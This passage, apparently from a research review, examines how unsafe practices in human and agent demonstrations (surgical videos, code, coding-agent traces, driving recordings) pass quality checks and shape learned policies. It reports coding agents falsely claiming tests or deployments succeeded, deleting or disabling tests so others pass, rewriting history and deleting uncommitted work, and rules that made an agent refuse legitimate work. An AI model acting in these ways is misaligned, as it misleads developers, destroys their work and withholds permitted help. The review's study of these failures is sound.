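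If a policy were trained on the Sichuan videos, about 85% of its examples would show surgeons proceeding without the view. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the Versius recordings, which include 99 gallbladder operations according to *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026). Nelson and colleagues labelled the phases and gestures in these operations and say that richer labels, including failure modes, are still needed. At an injury rate of 0.3% to 0.5%, there is a 61% to 74% chance that none of the 99 operations includes a major duct injury. But about 31 of them would lack the view at the Jordanian rate, and about 84 at the Sichuan rate.

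A test can also reward a robot for cutting too early. Chen and colleagues tested their policies on gallbladders whose duct and artery had swapped places or had not been fully dissected. They counted a trial as a success if the robot cut the target without damaging other tissue. Adding surgical videos to the training data raised the success rate on these organs by an average of 23.3 percentage points. This is good evidence of better aim, but a careful surgeon would keep dissecting a partly dissected organ before cutting anything.

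### Errors in recorded technique

Besides omitting checks, surgeons make small errors of movement. Hutchinson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments*, studied the JIGSAWS recordings, in which eight surgeons stitched fabric and passed a needle through rings with a da Vinci robot. An executional error was a failed or clumsy movement, such as needing several attempts, holding the needle at the wrong angle, dropping it, or moving an instrument out of the camera's view. Two or three annotators watched each gesture and agreed on a label, identifying at least one such error in 46% of 750 stitching gestures and 31% of 513 needle-passing gestures.

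Few of these errors would make an exercise look like a failure. The surgeons dropped the needle only three times while stitching. But they made an error in half of the gestures where they pushed it through the fabric, nearly always by needing several attempts or by pushing the needle sideways instead of along its curve. Fabric withstands the sideways movement, but a patient's tissue may tear, so the movement is a latent hazard for any policy that learns on fabric and then operates on people. Most of the out-of-view errors occurred while surgeons pulled the thread through. These are weaker evidence of habit because the surgeons could not move the camera in this exercise.

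A procedural error was a departure from the accepted order of gestures. A program found these errors by comparing each recording with a chart of permitted transitions.

| Surgeon's stated experience of robotic surgery | Stitching recordings with a procedural error | Needle-passing recordings with a procedural error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (over 100 hours) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| Intermediate (10–100 hours) | 2 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
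| Novice (under 10 hours) | 10 of 19 | 4 of 11 |

Experts therefore departed from the chart at least as often as novices. Some of the experts' departures were stylistic. One expert repeatedly made the same unusual transition while stitching, which Hutchinson and colleagues judged harmless. Novices' departures were more random. A policy should learn a consistent personal pattern more easily than random departures, whether or not the pattern is safe. Executional errors were more closely related to skill. In needle passing, recordings with low skill ratings contained more of them than those with high ratings.

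The finished stitches showed little sign of procedural errors. Recordings with more errors received clearly lower ratings for overall performance (correlation −0.62), but the correlation between errors and the quality of the final product was only −0.26, which could be due to chance.

Real operations contain errors too, though the counts depend on what reviewers look for. *The OR black box in urology* cites a median of 20 errors per operation from the first year of using one operating-room recorder. *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors* reports a median of one error per operation, and 92 in total, across 99 gallbladder removals. Different operations may explain part of this twentyfold gap, but different definitions of an error probably contribute too.

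Hospital paperwork would reveal even fewer errors. *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays* explains that staff often don't record errors and near misses because they correct them before the patient is harmed. A video shows both the error and the correction. SRT-H's developers recorded corrections separately and labelled them, but behaviour cloning on ordinary video would train the robot to copy the error too.

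### Who judges the errors, and whose operations get recorded

Trained reviewers can agree on errors when they work from a fixed list. In the study of 99 gallbladder removals, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a list can still omit a dangerous habit or include a harmless one, as the expert's unusual transition shows.

Surgeons' judgements of their own work are harder to compare. In Jordan, specialists in liver, bile duct and pancreas surgery recorded the critical view less often than other surgeons. Addasi and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have had harder cases or set a higher standard for saying they had achieved the view. Labels taken from such notes could therefore understate how safely the most careful surgeons operate.

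Publication may also remove obvious errors but keep latent hazards, because surgeons choose which operations to publish. They have little reason to pick one with visible bleeding, but a surgeon who misunderstands the critical view has no reason to withhold a video that lacks it.

Training exercises probably have the opposite bias, because beginners make more visible slips. Novices made 19 of the 39 stitching recordings in JIGSAWS. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) used seven experienced surgeons, who had performed between 65 and 1,500 procedures. They operated on animal organs and left out cutting the duct and artery, so the recordings omit the step where a missing view would matter most.

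Requiring patients' consent may exclude few operations from the recordings. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* reports recording 47 gynaecological operations and losing only one because a patient withdrew. Staff reluctance may be a greater obstacle, since *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* describes a culture of secrecy around events during surgery. Surgeons who know a recorder is running may also take more care than usual.

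### From a surgeon's habit to a robot's action

The SRT-H, GR00T-H, SurgVIL and rabbit policy papers report no unsafe robot action traced to a surgeon's habit. The faults they describe look more like problems of perception or control. For example, policies that Chen and colleagues trained only on artificial organs sometimes approached the wrong tube, but did so less often when also trained on surgical videos. None of these studies was designed to look for inherited habits. Yee and colleagues dropped 154 of their 1,003 raw recordings because of sensor faults, missing data or irrelevant content, and none for poor technique.

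In the rabbit experiments, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 mm from the point where they entered the body while the policy controlled the robot. Every breach of the 5 mm limit that day happened while a person was steering it.

Current surgical policies also fail so often that an unsafe habit inherited from the demonstrations would not stand out. GR00T-H completed a full stitching sequence on a silicone pad in 5 of 20 trials, and on pork belly it succeeded in cutting the thread in only two or three of every ten attempts. Even if a policy never failed, tests on eight gallbladders or four rabbits would be far too few to reveal a habit that injures one patient in 200.

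## What unsafe practice do code and coding traces contain?

Public code contains millions of leaked passwords and keys, along with flaws that attackers can exploit. Recordings of programming sessions also contain careless commands that don't appear in the finished code. As in driving and surgery, most of these practices do no harm at the time. A program still works with a password in its source file, and a programmer who deletes a folder without a backup usually deletes the right one.

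Many coding demonstrations now come from coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit files and run commands until a task is finished. An unsafe practice in an agent's recording may be a habit the agent learned from humans or a mistake of its own.

### Shortcuts and their triggers

A shop's website might look up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. This works when the visitor types "Smith", but a visitor who types database code may be able to reveal or delete other customers' records. This flaw is called SQL injection. Avoiding it takes almost no extra work, because the program can send the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

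| Practice | Why it usually ends well | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting users' text into a database query | Users type ordinary names and numbers | Someone types text that the database runs as a command |
| Turning off certificate checks, which confirm a server's identity | The right server answers | An impostor on the network answers instead |
| Writing a password or access key into source code | Only trusted colleagues read the code | An outsider obtains the code while the key still works |
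| Letting every account on a machine read and change a file | Only one person uses the machine | Another user, or a program an attacker controls, opens the file |
| Force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history with one's own copy | Nobody else has added work in the meantime | A colleague has |
| Deleting files before backing them up | Nobody needs the files | The command names the wrong folder, or the files were the only copy |
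| Skipping or removing a failing test | The program works in ordinary use | The program contains the fault that the test would have caught |

The trigger is usually a coincidence for force-pushing, deleting and skipping tests, like the cyclist at the junction, but for the other practices it is often an attacker who is looking for these flaws. The trigger probability can therefore be close to zero while a program runs on its author's laptop and rise sharply once it is on the internet.

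Like the password in the photo-sorting script, some of these acts are harmless in the right setting. A programmer who force-pushes to a branch that only she uses overwrites nobody else's work.

### What finished code, recordings and agent traces show

Finished code was the first large source of examples. Language models learn to program from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). An analyst can find a password, an unsafe query or a disabled certificate check by reading the code. But the code doesn't show much about how the programmer worked, such as whether she made a backup or ran the tests. A force-push can also remove the overwritten work from the visible history.

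A recording of a developer's screen and commands would show a force-push and any warning she dismissed. It could still omit what made the push safe, such as a message asking colleagues to stop work for ten minutes or a backup that runs every night.

Recordings of developers working with agents show less of the human's work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool. The logs contain the developer's requests and the agent's actions, and mark whether the developer or the agent wrote each committed line. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code, while the agent explained code, looked for bugs or handled version control. The logs of these sessions show the agent's part in detail but not the developer's typing.

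Agent traces are the most complete of these records. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 sessions from GitHub's own agent service, mostly with their full logs. Each log contains the request, the agent's written reasoning, and every command with its result. A pull request, the set of changes an agent submits for review, omits most of this, including which commands the agent ran, whether it ran the tests, and what it did when they failed.

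Even a complete trace can mislead, because each session on GitHub's service runs in a fresh sandbox, a temporary environment separate from the developer's own machine. Deleting the wrong folder there does little damage, but a policy that copies the command on a laptop could destroy a lot of unsaved work.

Developers already use agent traces as demonstrations. Baumann and colleagues list eight public collections of these traces that contain no human prompts. At least two, CoderForge-Preview and the Agent Data Protocol, are presented as training data for other agents. Those agents could pick up human habits second-hand, along with any new habits developed by the agent that produced the traces.

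### Secrets and flaws in committed code

The largest count of unsafe practice in public code is of secrets, such as passwords and access keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, up 34% from the year before. Developers made about 1.94 billion public commits that year, so there were roughly 15 new secrets per 1,000 commits.

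A leaked secret can stay dangerous for years. In January 2026 the company retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked. Internal repositories (project folders), whose owners rely on outsiders never getting in, are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret.

Some unsafe practice comes from following published instructions. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software, and 2,117 of them were valid. Popular setup guides often include instructions to put keys directly into those files. A programmer who follows one gets a working connection and sees no sign of a problem.

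Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a leak rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. This doesn't show that the agent caused the extra leaks, since people who use it may build more programs that need access keys. GitGuardian also points out that developers still decide what to accept and publish.

Baumann and colleagues measured a wider range of flaws. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known unsafe patterns, on each project before and after every commit, and counted the findings that appeared only afterwards. Commits written entirely by humans introduced 0.12 findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.47 where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code. The findings included SQL injection and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

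The difference is large, but the comparison is rough. The rate for all commits was 0.13, which suggests that human-only commits supplied most of the added lines, although they came from only a quarter of the sessions. If some of those commits were bulk additions of data or borrowed code, they would lower the human rate. Semgrep also looks for patterns in the text, so it can flag harmless code and miss a flaw caused by a missing check.

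A rate per line is also closer to the share of all code that is unsafe than to the share of database queries that are unsafe, because most lines of code have nothing to do with databases. One finding per 8,300 lines could occur whether nearly all database queries are safe or a large minority are unsafe.

### Careless commands

Counts of careless commands mostly cover mistakes that somebody noticed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, some from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118 of them. About 90% caused the developer only extra effort or a loss of trust, and 1,361 caused damage that was easy to reverse.

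Agents did damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. In these, they rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work, finalised a release without confirmation, or downgraded essential packages. A language model judged the severity and agreed with human experts 64% of the time, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

The method's design also tends to exclude latent hazards, because a developer who sees a careless command succeed has nothing to complain about. Tang and colleagues had a language model extract 29,896 possible episodes and then check each one against the conversation. A common reason for rejection was that the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction, even though the model had classed the agent's behaviour as bad. This was the right choice for a study of developers' complaints, but some of the 13,778 rejected episodes might have been more useful than the accepted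 ones for an audit of unsafe practice.

In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported its work, for example by claiming that tests or a deployment had succeeded when they had not. An analyst who sorted traces by their closing messages would mistake some of these episodes for successes.

Richards and colleagues have logs that could support a better count of dangerous actions. The logs contain 28.5 million tool calls (individual actions such as opening a file), and 37.4% of these, more than ten million, involve the command line. The team's first analysis sorts the actions by type but doesn't report how many were dangerous.

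*Introducing Consort* (2026) cites earlier reports that agents disable or delete tests so that the rest pass. It also cites evidence that agents add mocks (stand-ins for real components) in a larger share of commits than human developers do. A test that relies on mocks checks less of the real program. The higher share of commits with mocks suggests that agents don't simply reproduce human habits at the human rate.

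### Failures that testers provoked

Researchers can also provoke unsafe behaviour instead of waiting for it. *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) started from 400 problems reported by users of three coding agents. In one, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI to tidy a folder. The agent said it had moved the files, found that it had not, and eventually said it had lost them.

The researchers extracted 47 patterns of work and 128 types of action from these reports and combined them into 647 test cases on a copy of Click, a small open-source Python project. They ran every case with five combinations of agent and model, 3,235 runs in all. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 anomalies. Two researchers reviewed the evidence for each and confirmed 642.

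Of the 642 anomalies, 134 were critical, 140 were failures to produce the expected result, and 368 were minor. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accounted for 175, including 63 critical ones. Claude Code had 119 with Claude 4.5 Haiku and 87 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI's Codex CLI had 166 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and 95 with GPT-4o-mini. All five are small or older models, chosen partly to limit cost.

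In one run, the researchers told the agent to undo its earlier work by deleting a test report. The agent deleted the report, but then recreated it by running the tests again, and tried to edit an unrelated test file. An analyst who saw only the final folder would find a valid report and might not suspect a problem.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, derived rules for agents from 461 of these 642 traces. For each trace, they identified the action that went wrong, its circumstances and its result. They then merged the 461 findings into 15 rules in five groups.

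| Group | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the project and finding files | 2 | Confirm the exact path instead of inventing a substitute |
| Running commands and recovering from errors | 3 | After a failure, find the cause before making one limited retry |
| Changing the project | 5 | Don't weaken a failing check unless the task is to change it |
| Changing files, version history and outside systems | 2 | Preview exactly what a command will affect before running it |
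| Producing files and reports | 3 | Report anything that failed or remains unverified |

Each rule states when it applies, what to avoid, when the same action is acceptable, and what to do instead. For example, an agent may change a failing test if the user asked it to correct the test, but may not change it to hide a bug in the program. A search for edited tests would not distinguish these cases, so an auditor needs to see the user's instruction as well as the agent's action.

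Dai and Wang tried the rules on 100 other tasks, running each task three times with the rules and three times without. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved abnormally in 69.0% of runs without the rules and 26.7% with them. With the rules, it also began refusing legitimate work, in 19.3% of runs. Every task included a step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, so the 69.0% is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

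### Code that works but fails security tests

Current agents usually write code that works, but they usually write insecure code in situations where people have made security mistakes before. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code from a project and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. The three tasks for each vulnerability were to rewrite a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project.

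The task descriptions never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked, and others tried the attack that had succeeded against the original code. In a separate run, the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code to each task.

| Model | Code works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | – |
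| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | – |

Without the reminder, the six models together produced 2,347 working solutions, and 1,773 of them (76%) failed the security tests. The proportion was the same for SQL injection, where 90 of 118 working solutions failed.

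In one task, the agents had to write a service that connects a storage folder to a computer by running a system command. Four models passed the folder's name to the command as a separate argument. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 inserted it into a command string for the shell, which would also run any command hidden in the name. All six versions passed the same 12 functional tests. A developer who chose training examples by those tests alone would include the two unsafe versions.

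The models did worst when security depended on an unstated rule. Their code avoided memory errors in 34.3% of attempts, often because a carefully written loop includes the necessary check anyway, but it kept confidential information from leaking in only 0.7%.

Wu and colleagues chose situations in which a serious mistake was possible and favoured complicated ones, so these percentages don't describe everyday programming. Most code that agents write presents no opportunity for such a mistake. The results are closer to a within-context share than Semgrep's rate per line is, but the contexts were chosen to be difficult.

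### Copied flaws and other causes

Wu and colleagues had security experts examine 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model. The experts found several causes, so a failed security test doesn't by itself show that an agent copied a human mistake. However, GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more often than any other model.

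One of the clearer cases involved libheif, a library for reading image files. The original code took the first item from a list without checking whether the list was empty, so a malformed image could crash the program. Five models included a check, but GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a version with the same structure and fault as the original.

The other models' failures looked different. Kimi-K3 left out any protection the description didn't mention. GLM-5.3 tended to allow whatever the description left unclear, and many of Qwen3.8-Max's failures were programs that froze or ran too slowly. Some of these tendencies might still come from training data, since human programmers also build only what the specification asks for, but the attempts alone can't show whether they do.

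An agent may also copy flaws from the project it is working on. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code follows the surrounding structure and so reproduces the original flaw, while one that writes a larger part makes its own choices. For five of the six models, the share of working solutions that were secure was higher on the larger tasks than on single functions. It rose from 21% to 36% for GPT-5.6-Sol, but by only a few points for most of the others.

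The reminder raised the share of working, secure solutions by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models that received it, so those three could write many of the safe versions but didn't do so by default. A policy that learned from a mixture of careful and careless code would be expected to behave this way, but so would one that had learned to do only what the user asks.

The benchmark also cannot show whether agents are more careless than people, because it consists of mistakes that programmers had already made in real software. The original code therefore fails the security tests in every task.

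## Why do ordinary quality checks miss it?

Most quality checks score a demonstration by how it ended, how much it resembles other demonstrations, or how closely a policy reproduces it. A demonstration with a latent hazard can pass all of them. A rolling stop at an empty junction ends well and looks like other drivers' rolling stops, and a policy that copies it gets a perfect score for matching the human. People who label the recordings may notice the incomplete stop, but they may have instructions to ignore it.

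### Coding traces that pass their tests

Developers of coding agents routinely filter traces by outcome. According to *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), they run an existing agent several times on each reported bug and keep the traces that pass the tests or satisfy a judge. *SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started with 67,074 public traces. The agent had fixed the bug in 32,161 of them (48%), so an outcome filter would keep those and drop the other 34,913.

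The filter doesn't check how the agent reached the fix. For example, Zheng and colleagues describe a successful trace in which the agent edited code before reading it, found the official fix in the project's version history, and changed files it didn't need to change. An agent can also pass the tests with code that an attacker could exploit, as Wu and colleagues found in most of the working solutions they tested.

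Zheng and colleagues therefore select among the successful traces in two stages. In the first, a program gives each trace five scores between 0 and 1 and averages them. It checks whether the agent read the project before its first edit and ran a test after its last one, whether it repeated an action needlessly, and whether it looked up the fix. It also ranks the trace by the share of tool calls that worked and compares the size of the change with the official fix. The program groups similar bugs and keeps the best traces from the groups, 10% of the total.

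In the second stage, a language model divides each remaining trace into segments, such as a search for every use of a function. It scores each segment from 0 to 10 based on how much it contributes to the fix, how easily a model could learn from it, and its risks, such as unsafe operations. Segments that score below 7 stay in the trace as context but are left out of the training loss, so the policy isn't trained to reproduce them.

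The researchers trained three models on different selections of traces and tested them on the 500 bugs in SWE-Bench Verified:

| Model | All successes | Random 10% | Selected 10%, all segments | Selected 10%, best segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.8% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 41.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 51.0% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 53.2% |

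The 10% share and the cut-off of 7 were chosen using the third model on this same benchmark, which may inflate that model's result. But the other two models gained more, so the successful traces probably did contain many steps not worth copying.

These figures measure how many bugs the models fixed, not how safely they worked. In the first stage, a trace would lose no points if the agent wrote a working access key into the source code, but it might lose some if the agent added a security check that the official fix lacked. If the agent changed 20 lines where the official fix changed 10, the score for size would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the average by 0.1. The second stage could catch the access key, but the language model combines contribution and risk in a single score, so a risky segment that was essential to the fix might still reach 7.

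Li and colleagues changed how they collected traces instead of filtering finished ones. Their collector pauses an agent at a chosen point, tries two next steps from the same saved state, and continues with the more promising one. In one example, the agent had edited code and could either keep reading or run the tests. The collector tried both and continued with the tests.

The researchers collected 1,500 traces by each of three methods and trained a separate model on each set, including the failures. Ordinary sampling produced 292 successes. The collector produced 329, but the bug-fix rate of the model trained on its traces was only 0.11 percentage points higher on a multilingual benchmark. When the collector also used earlier attempts to decide where to pause, it produced 345 successes, and the trained model's rate rose another 2.22 points.

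The number of successes was therefore a poor guide to the value of the traces on that benchmark. The evidence is not strong, because the 95% interval for the second gain runs from −0.2 to 4.6 points, and on another benchmark the two gains were similar, at 0.73 and 0.87 points. Even with the best collector, about 10% of the traces where the agent edited code had no check after the last edit.

### Removing outliers and low scores

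Outlier removal discards demonstrations that lie far from the rest on some recorded measure, such as speed or steering angle. It works well against faulty sensors but badly against an unsafe practice that is common in its context, because the safe demonstrations are then the unusual ones.

Tesla's figure for stop signs implies five full stops in 1,000 approaches. If the 995 rolling stops averaged 5 mph with a standard deviation of 1 mph, discarding every speed more than three standard deviations from the overall average would remove all five full stops and perhaps one or two of the rolling stops.

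Outlier removal may catch a hazardous practice that is rare in its context, but it may also discard demonstrations the policy needs, such as a driver braking hard for a child. It will probably miss omissions. For example, a surgeon who cuts without confirming the anatomy may move the instruments just as other surgeons do.

Developers can instead remove demonstrations that score badly on safety measures, but this only catches problems those measures cover. The designers of NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark built from nuPlan recordings, reported removing scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8 out of 1. In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that this score left out lane keeping and traffic lights. They applied newer measures to the 103,288 training scenes and found that the human driver failed the lane-keeping check in 9,982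 and the traffic-light check in 2,156. At least 34 scenes also scored below the original threshold and should have been removed.

The demonstrator's score can also stay the same when the demonstrations become safer to learn from. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zimmerlin and colleagues, who changed how a simulated expert driver braked for pedestrians. The expert's rate of collisions with pedestrians did not change, but policies trained on the new demonstrations had about a quarter as many of these collisions as policies trained on the old ones.

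### Scores that treat the human as correct

Many developers score a driving policy by how close it stays to the recorded human path. A common score is the average displacement error:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - x_t^{\text{human}} \rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the position the policy chooses at time step $t$, $x_t^{\text{human}}$ is the human's position, and $T$ is the number of steps. Cornelisse observes in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that the recorded human path always has an error of zero.

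If the human rolled through a junction at a steady 5 mph, a policy that does the same has an error of zero. A policy that stands still for two seconds and then sets off at 5 mph has an average error of about 3.4 metres over four seconds. The score therefore penalises the full stop.

Closeness to the recorded path is also a poor guide to safety when the human drove well. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CLOVER* that a path near the recorded one can still lead to a collision or leave the road, while one further away can be good. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared 83 driving policies in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* and found almost no correlation between displacement error and how well the policies drove in an interactive simulator.

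Cao and colleagues' own benchmark, NAVSIM v2, scores driving against traffic and safety rules instead. A policy proposes a four-second path, and a program simulates it among the surrounding traffic. *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the score as

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5(\text{TTC}+\text{EP})+2(\text{EC}+\text{HC}+\text{LK})}{16}$$

The first four terms penalize causing a collision (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and running a red light (TLC). A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The others reward progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort (HC and EC).

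The human comes back into the score through a filter, which *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes out for each measure $m$:

$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0 \\ m(\text{policy}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the human scored zero on any measure except EC, the benchmark's filter gives the policy full marks on that measure, whatever the policy does. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter applies only to the original recordings, not to the synthetic scenes in the benchmark's second stage.

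Suppose the recorded driver ran a red light. A policy that also runs it would normally score zero, but the filter sets traffic light compliance (TLC) to 1, so the policy can still get a perfect score. A policy that waits at the light gets the same TLC score but may lose marks for progress, so the benchmark could favour the policy that copies the violation.

Cao and colleagues used the filter to avoid penalising justified manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass a stationary obstacle, and to protect policies from annotation errors. If a dataset wrongly records a green light as red, the human who drove through it fails the check, and so would any sensible policy. But the human also scores zero after a real violation, so the filter cancels the policy's penalty in that case too. They warned that the filter could hide important failures because human driving is "not always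 a gold standard for safety".

NAVSIM v2's score explained about 80% of the variation in how well policies drove in the interactive simulator, but the comparison left out lane keeping and traffic lights because the simulator did not support them. The result is therefore weak evidence that cancelling those penalties does no harm.

The filter can also distort results when the human did nothing wrong. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that drove straight ahead with no information about other road users. It scored 79.6 out of 100 over 12,146 scenes, while a replay of the human's driving scored 74.0.

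The cause was a numerical fault that sent both the policy's and the human's simulated paths kilometres off course. The human then failed several checks in nearly every scene, so the filter cancelled the policy's penalties for the same failures. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step, the policy scored 13.3 and the human 88.9. In a smaller test of 450 scenes, replacing only the faulty calculation also put the human back ahead, with the filter still on.

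### When the filter writes the training labels

The same rule has also affected training. GTRS is a driving policy that chooses from a fixed set of 16,384 candidate paths. Its developers' label generator simulates every candidate in every training scene and records the candidate's score on each measure. The policy learns to predict these labels and uses its predictions to choose a path.

If the human failed a measure, the released generator marks all 16,384 candidates as passing it. Guo and colleagues reran the generator without this rule to recover the original labels. With the rule on, their copy reproduced the published labels exactly in all but ten of the 103,288 scenes, so the comparison is reliable.

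The rule changed labels in 12,576 scenes, or 12.2%. In 11,237 of these, some candidates had passed the measure in question and others had failed, so the rule erased a distinction that training would have used. In the other 1,339, every candidate had failed, so there was no distinction to erase.

| Measure the human failed | Scenes where the rule applied | Scenes where it erased a distinction |
|---|---|---|
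| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 9,831 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 1,099 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 490 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 9 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 5 |

Some scenes appear in more than one row, but lane keeping accounts for 79% of the affected scenes, and the human was often right in those. A path fails the lane-keeping check if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of the route for two seconds outside a junction. In nearly a third of the lane-keeping scenes where the rule erased a distinction, the human never strayed more than a metre from the centre. The human strayed more than 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane, in only 9% of them.

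Many of these drivers were probably making room for a parked car or a cyclist, so most of the 12,576 scenes are poor evidence of latent hazards. The 2,156 traffic-light failures would be more serious if real, but errors in the recorded signals could explain some of them, as they did in the Waymo data.

Even when the human was right, the rule marks paths as passing that are very different from the human's. In the median lane-keeping scene, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates had failed before the rule marked them as passing. These candidates typically strayed about 6.1 metres from the centre of the route at their furthest point, compared with 1.4 metres for the human. If a driver moves a metre to the left to pass a parked van, a path that veers off the road to the right also gets full marks for lane keeping. Other labels still count against 82% of the candidates the rule marked as passing, because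 they failed at least one other check.

The trained policy was much worse at judging lane keeping in scenes of this kind. Guo and colleagues measured how often it ranked a candidate that kept its lane above one that did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In test scenes it had not trained on, the median was 0.7095 where the human had failed the lane-keeping check and 0.9807 in comparable scenes where the human had passed. A second policy, Hydra-MDP, whose released configuration uses the same label file, scored 0.6627 and 0.9761.

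Little of the drop comes from the affected scenes being harder to judge in general. The researchers tested this by comparing the GTRS policy's lane-keeping predictions with its predictions of whether a path would leave the drivable area, a measure whose labels the rule had never changed. The lane-keeping predictions fell behind the drivable-area predictions by 0.24 more in the affected scenes than in the comparable ones.

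Guo and colleagues then continued training the released policy for 300 steps, three times with the published labels and three times with the original ones. In the affected test scenes, the original labels raised its ability to judge lane keeping by 0.11 to 0.13, which narrowed but did not close the gap. The policy's own lane keeping, scored without the filter, rose by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points in scenes where the human had failed any of the five measures, and by less than one point elsewhere.

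The overall driving score did not clearly improve, even without the filter, and neither did traffic-light compliance, driving direction or collisions. The policy's successive plans also became less consistent, especially in the affected scenes. The experiment was short and started from a policy that had already learned from the altered labels, so training from scratch might have a larger effect. So far, there is evidence that the rule weakens lane keeping, but not that removing it makes driving safer overall.

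Removing the rule also leaves the policy with no way to prefer one path to another in 1,589 scenes, because the original labels exclude all 16,384 candidates there. As a compromise, Guo and colleagues also tried leaving a measure out of training in scenes where the human failed it, but they could not detect a clear effect in the affected scenes.

### Signs that annotators were told to ignore

In 2024, Business Insider published allegations from Tesla employees who labelled video for the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system. The footage came from Tesla's test drivers and from customers who had agreed to share it, according to *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024). Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former workers, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. Some said the company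 had told them to ignore signs that banned U-turns or right turns on red.

The report, as quoted by Quartz, explains that these workers would therefore not train the system to obey the signs. One former worker described "a driver-first mentality" and thought the aim was for the car to drive as a human would. A current employee in Buffalo said the instruction had made the annotators uncomfortable, according to Futurism. The employee said the general response to workers' concerns was "Mind your business and your pay grade". Neither InsideEVs nor Futurism reports a reply from Tesla. The workers described their instructions, not what the cars learned from the labels, so their accounts don't show that any car made an illegal turn as a result.

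An instruction like this can hide an unsafe practice from later checks. Suppose a clip shows a driver turning right on red past a sign that forbids it. A program that compares the driver's path with the labelled signs can flag the turn only if the annotator labelled that sign. Having a second annotator label the same clip would not help, because anyone who follows the instruction leaves out the same sign.

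The instruction could also affect more recordings than NAVSIM's filter does, which cancels a penalty only where the recorded driver failed the check. Annotators who skip every "No Turn on Red" sign also leave it unlabelled in clips where the driver obeyed it, so in the labelled data those drivers appear to wait at a red light for no reason.

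## When does a learned policy drop a rare practice, and when does it repeat it more often?

Whether a policy drops a practice or repeats it depends mainly on how the policy chooses actions from its predictions, and on how common the practice is among situations the policy can't distinguish. A policy that samples from its predictions follows each practice about as often as the demonstrators did. One that always takes the most likely action drops minority practices and follows majority ones every time. One that averages the demonstrations may do something nobody demonstrated.

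### Sampling, taking the likeliest action, and averaging

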